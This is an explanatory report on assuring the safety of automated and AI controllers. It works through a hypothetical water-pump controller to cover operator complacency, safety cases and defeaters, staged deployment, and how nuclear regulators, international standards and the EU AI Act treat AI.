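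Making the automation less reliable does not solve the problem of complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Complacency affects experts as well as novices.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. When automated support is reliable, people and machines together perform better as the degree of automation rises. Extra human intervention can add delays or mistakes, as Waymo's remote assistant did in Austin.

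Both findings can be true. Suppose a controller makes 10,000 decisions and gets ten wrong. A supervisor who catches a third of the wrong decisions prevents about three errors, but if they also override one in 1,000 correct decisions, they add ten. The total rises from 10 to about 17. The supervisor reduces total errors only if they wrongly override fewer than about one in 3,000 correct decisions. Average performance depends mainly on the thousands of decisions the machine gets right, but a protective layer is useful only for the ten it gets wrong. A supervisor who causes ten harmless pump stops but prevents three floods may still be worth having.

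Laboratory results are an uncertain guide to behaviour in a control room. *Understanding Is Key* reports a study of railway signallers at work that only partly reproduced the laboratory results. How often signallers intervened depended more on how well they understood the automation than on how reliable they thought it was. Those who understood it better intervened less and were more content to leave it unmonitored. Training may therefore reduce needless overrides but also make operators less watchful.

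The water company can measure what share of faults its operators catch by inserting simulated ones into ordinary shifts. If they catch a third, it can claim one overflow per station in about 1,500 years, rather than 10,000. The tests should include a frozen reading on the operators' screen. The company should claim no benefit from supervision for that fault unless operators can check the water level another way.

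## Safety cases and what regulators accept

The water company could now have several kinds of evidence about its pump controller, including a record of demands handled without failure, simulated runs, a proof about frozen readings and a fault tree. A manager can't decide whether to switch the controller on from any one of these alone. Engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment.

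### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the larger claim. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree with the main claim at the top.

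The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. "The controller passed 3,000 simulated runs" is evidence and "the controller is safe" is a claim, but the case also needs an argument for why the simulated runs resemble real ones. A defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false or that the argument for it does not work.

### A safety case for one known error

Suppose the water company has retrained its controller to stop relying on outdated level readings. It wants to claim that the current version leaves the pump running on an outdated reading in no more than one in 100 radio dropouts at its forty stations. This claim specifies the version, the place, the error and the maximum rate per dropout, so an observer could disprove it. It does not cover sensor drift, which needs its own safety case.

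| Step | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | The old version erred because it ignored the age of readings | Engineers reproduce the error on a test bench, and it disappears when they add the reading's age as an input | The pump runs on although the controller had the correct age |
| 2. Variants | The correction covers other kinds of outdated reading | A proof for readings frozen at any level, and tests on variants withheld from training | Old values arrive in a new pattern and the pump runs on |
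| 3. Side effects | The correction has broken nothing important | Replays of every recorded error and of ordinary days, including quiet nights | The new version fails in a serious case that the old one handled |
| 4. Distribution | Every station runs this version | A software fingerprint from each controller, including spares | One controller returns a different fingerprint |
| 5. Detection | The company would notice a recurrence | Staff introduce faults unannounced and find all of them in the log | An introduced fault is missing from the log |
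| 6. Rate | The error recurs in at most one in 100 dropouts | A run of clean dropouts in service | The error recurs during the count |

If each station fills its tank twice a day and the link drops out in 1% of fillings, the company sees about 292 dropouts a year. From the record alone, it would need 299 clean dropouts for 95% confidence, which takes about a year. If steps 1 and 2 justify 90% confidence that the rate is at most one in 1,000, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only 83, which takes about three and a half months.

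The count is useless without steps 4 and 5, although they do not shorten it. If the log records only 80% of recurrences, the classical requirement rises from 299 to 373. Step 3 does not concern the known error, but it belongs in the case because the company should not install a correction that causes a worse error elsewhere.

The 95% confidence in step 6 assumes that steps 4 and 5 hold. If the company has a 5% doubt about each of those as well, its overall confidence falls to 85%. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, cites a similar point from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, that adding claims that must all be true lowers confidence in the final judgement. Elgin recommends using fewer facts and a theory that explains how they support the conclusion. In the pump case, the diagnosis in step 1 is that theory, because it predicts which other readings should cause trouble and engineers can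 test the prediction.

### Counter-evidence in Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter way to build safety cases. When engineers split a claim into smaller ones, they must add a side-claim that justifies the split. They must also assess how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose the company replays the original dropout and the new version stops the pump. It would do so whether the retraining had taught it to distrust old readings or it had only memorised that one case, so the test does little to distinguish the two explanations. Now suppose the engineers test it on 20 variants withheld from training. If a version that learned the general rule has a 90% chance of passing all 20, and one that memorised the case has a 10% chance, passing all 20 multiplies the odds in favour of the general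 rule by nine.

Engineers using Assurance 2.0 write defeaters, or objections to the case's claims, into the safety case. A technician might object that the new version could lock the pump out on a quiet night, as the company's earlier rule did. The engineers can show that the objection is mistaken, change the design or the claim to meet it, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. Whichever they choose, they keep the objection and their answer on record. This helps prevent repeated errors because an engineer who joins five years later can see why the controller checks the pump's status and will be less likely to remove the check.

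### A method for AI systems

Traditional safety cases rely on engineers having written a specification and on the system not changing after approval. Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue that many AI systems meet neither condition. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. A supplier may also update the model without telling the company that uses it, leaving a safety case that describes a version no longer running. In the pump example, an unannounced update would defeat step 4 at every station at once.

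Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence that appear in AI safety cases and provide templates for combining them. The templates cover recurring problems such as frequent updates and tasks with no agreed right answer. For such tasks, developers often argue that the new system is no worse than the existing one. Lee and colleagues warn that this argument is weaker, partly because the existing system may never have been certified. For example, a utility might show that its controller makes no more errors than its operators, but this establishes very little if nobody knows how often the operators err.

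The method also links claims to live measurements, so monitoring data can reopen a claim after approval. A proposed registry would store verified cases and let oversight bodies compare them. If the water company in the next valley could read the pump case there, it would learn about both the error and the correction. The method's main demonstration is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents errors in a plant.

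### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed STPA, has argued that people told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. The 2006 Nimrod accident supports her argument. The British military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. That long operating history made them less likely to look for the fault.

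Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that the search for defeaters makes looking for faults part of the job. This is a good answer if the searcher is independent and gains nothing from approval, but a team that writes both the case and the objections can choose objections it already knows how to answer. A company could test its reviewers by planting a few serious flaws in a draft and counting how many they find.

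More recently, Bloomfield has worried that software can now produce large, consistent safety cases that nobody understands. People tend to believe they understand a complex system until somebody asks them to explain it step by step, and a fluent document makes this mistake easier to make. Bloomfield therefore proposes that each participant write down what they understand, for colleagues to challenge. A second document would justify why the available understanding is enough for the decision. These proposals are at an early stage, and Bloomfield offers only initial ideas for testing them.

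Bloomfield also cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt's warning that people tend to force unprecedented events into familiar categories. Investigators of repeated errors are especially prone to this. If Waymo had treated the January violation as a repeat of the fault it had already corrected, it could have missed the remote assistant's mistake.

### Introducing a system in stages

A manager can give an automated system partial control. Zhao and colleagues, in their framework for neural networks, describe a practice in which an operator accepts the risk of a system that has too little supporting evidence, but restricts how it may run. The operator relaxes the restrictions as confidence grows. The water company could do this in four stages.

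| Stage | What the controller does | Condition for entry | Withdraw the controller if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends commands to an operator | It passes every recorded error and every withheld variant in simulation | It recommends repeating a corrected error |
| Parallel running | Issues commands that go only to a log, while the old controller runs the pumps | Three months without dangerous advice | It commands "run" during a dropout |
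| Limited authority | Runs the pumps at four stations in working hours | 83 clean dropouts in the log, and recent tests of the float switches | A float switch has to act |
| Wider authority | Runs the pumps at all forty stations | 299 clean dropouts under its own control | The error recurs, or the monitoring fails a test |

Parallel running may be safer than giving advice, because the controller's commands are only logged, while operators may follow a wrong recommendation. A company worried about this could put parallel running first. But the log cannot show how the tank would respond to the commands, so that remains untested until the controller has some authority.

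The third stage produces evidence slowly. Even if it ran around the clock, four stations would have only about 29 dropouts a year, so collecting 299 would take a decade. Staff can speed this up by switching off the radio link on purpose. One test a day at each station, at varied tank levels, would produce 299 dropouts in about 75 days.

The company should fix the withdrawal rules before the first stage, while nobody depends on the new controller. Austin's school district and Waymo argued about suspending service only after the violations had continued. The old controller also has to stay installed and tested, or the company will have nothing to return to. As with any test that requires a clean record, even a controller ten times better than its target will fail the test about a quarter of the time, so the company will sometimes withdraw a good system. It should therefore also decide in advance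 on the conditions for reinstating the controller.

### The American nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates AI tools as part of the activities it already regulates, rather than regulating AI as a separate technology. In October 2024, it published a gap assessment by the Southwest Research Institute. The assessment covered more than 500 regulatory guides and found existing rules and guidance generally sufficient for AI.

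The assessment also found potential gaps in 71 guides. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) sorts these into eight categories. One is "implied manual actions", where a guide is written as if a person does the work. Others include test programmes before start-up that may leave out AI, and periodic testing and monitoring afterwards. The assessment recommended new guidance on data quality, systematic testing for rare events, fail-safe design and how to test computations and predictions. It also recommended a pilot programme and a review of other federal agencies' practices.

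None of these recommendations specifies how long an operating record needs to be. According to *GURU*, a paper by a company that develops AI for such plants, the assessment also calls for physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. If so, even a flawless operating record would not be enough for a learning controller in those roles.

The NRC working group that took up the recommendations considered nine options and preferred guidance suited to each use. The options it found least attractive included new rulemaking, no change and reliance on existing AI standards, which do not readily address the gaps. Dennis notes that applicants and evaluators both find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. The NRC was still discussing regulatory and technical questions about AI at a public workshop in September 2026.

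In May 2026 the NRC proposed Part 57, a faster licensing route for small reactors. According to The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a design would qualify only if an accident gave a person at the site boundary a dose of no more than 1 rem. The reactor could hold no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants include remote or autonomous operation. The NRC would therefore rely heavily on limiting the harm a failure could do, which is easier to demonstrate than a very low failure rate in a new controller.

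Under the proposal, a company could begin construction before receiving a permit if reactors of the same design had already been built and operated, according to the NRC's summary. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) defines such designs as ones the agency has already approved in a licensing proceeding, and adds further conditions. Questions settled for the first reactor would also stay settled for similar ones. This saves time, but a flaw that reviewers missed in the first reactor could be repeated in every copy. In comments published by the California Attorney General, state attorneys general object that the NRC would decide applications case by case with few objective benchmarks. A presidential order requires the final rule by 23 November 2026.

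A separate rule, which the NRC finalised in October 2026, accepts earlier experience more directly. Developers who tested a reactor under the Department of Energy or the Department of War can use that authorisation to help demonstrate the safety functions of a commercial version. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, they must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. These conditions resemble those for a "proven in use" claim. The NRC still makes its own safety evaluation.

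American rules for existing power reactors come close to requiring operators to report repeated errors. When an operator files an event report, it must mention any similar earlier events it knows of at the same plant. It does not have to mention similar events at another company's plant, although separate rules on defective components cover some of those. The operator must also find the cause of any significant quality problem and act to prevent a repeat. The proposed Part 57 would have its own subpart on reporting defects. It would also let applicants use an industry-approved programme instead of the quality assurance rules that contain the duty to prevent repeats. Such a programme can include the same duty, but reviewers would need to check that it does.

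### The British nuclear regulator

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires operators to justify safety through a safety case. Bloomfield traces this to the regulator's Safety Assessment Principles, under which operators must show that they both understand and control the hazards. An operator that installed a learning controller would have trouble meeting this requirement if it could not explain when the controller might fail, even if the controller had an excellent record.

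For software on which safety depends, ONR looks for evidence of high-quality development and, separately, independent checking of the finished product, which can include statistical testing. Operating history can strengthen a case but cannot replace either of these. Site licences also require operators to record, investigate and report incidents, whether or not they are repeats.

In September 2024, ONR, the NRC and Canada's regulator published joint principles on AI. They recommend continuous monitoring, modular design and clear documentation, according to MeriTalk. The regulators call the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry. A developer may want to correct a model by retraining it every month, while a plant may need much longer to review a single change. The principles are guidance and do not require anyone to report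 a repeated error.

### International standards

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, offers guidance on functional safety and AI but sets no requirements. It classifies AI first by its use, since a network that performs a safety function needs more scrutiny than one that could only affect safety indirectly. It then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Class II also requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows of sufficient methods.

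A small frozen network with a proof and a verified monitor might fall into Class II. A large language model that controls a plant directly would be hard to place outside Class III. A joint committee has been working on a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Engineers can still use the "proven in use" route in IEC 61508 for conventional equipment around the AI. Neither that standard nor the technical report requires an operator to report a repeated error to a regulator, so that duty has to come from a law, licence or contract.

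### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. They must also test the systems against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand, but the Act lets them choose the numbers. For critical infrastructure, they can assess their own compliance without involving an outside body.

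These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Older systems may therefore face weaker requirements than newer ones, as with CAISO's contracts.

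The Act has no counterpart to "proven in use". Developers must collect performance data throughout a system's life and use them to update the risk assessment, but a good record does not exempt them from their other duties. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the developer planned and documented the change in the original one. A company that expects to retrain its controller after each error can therefore seek approval in advance for a defined correction process.

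Developers must report serious incidents, and must do so within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. This duty depends on the harm caused, regardless of how often the fault occurs. If the same fault left the pump running at all forty stations but the float switches prevented every overflow, the company would probably have nothing to report.
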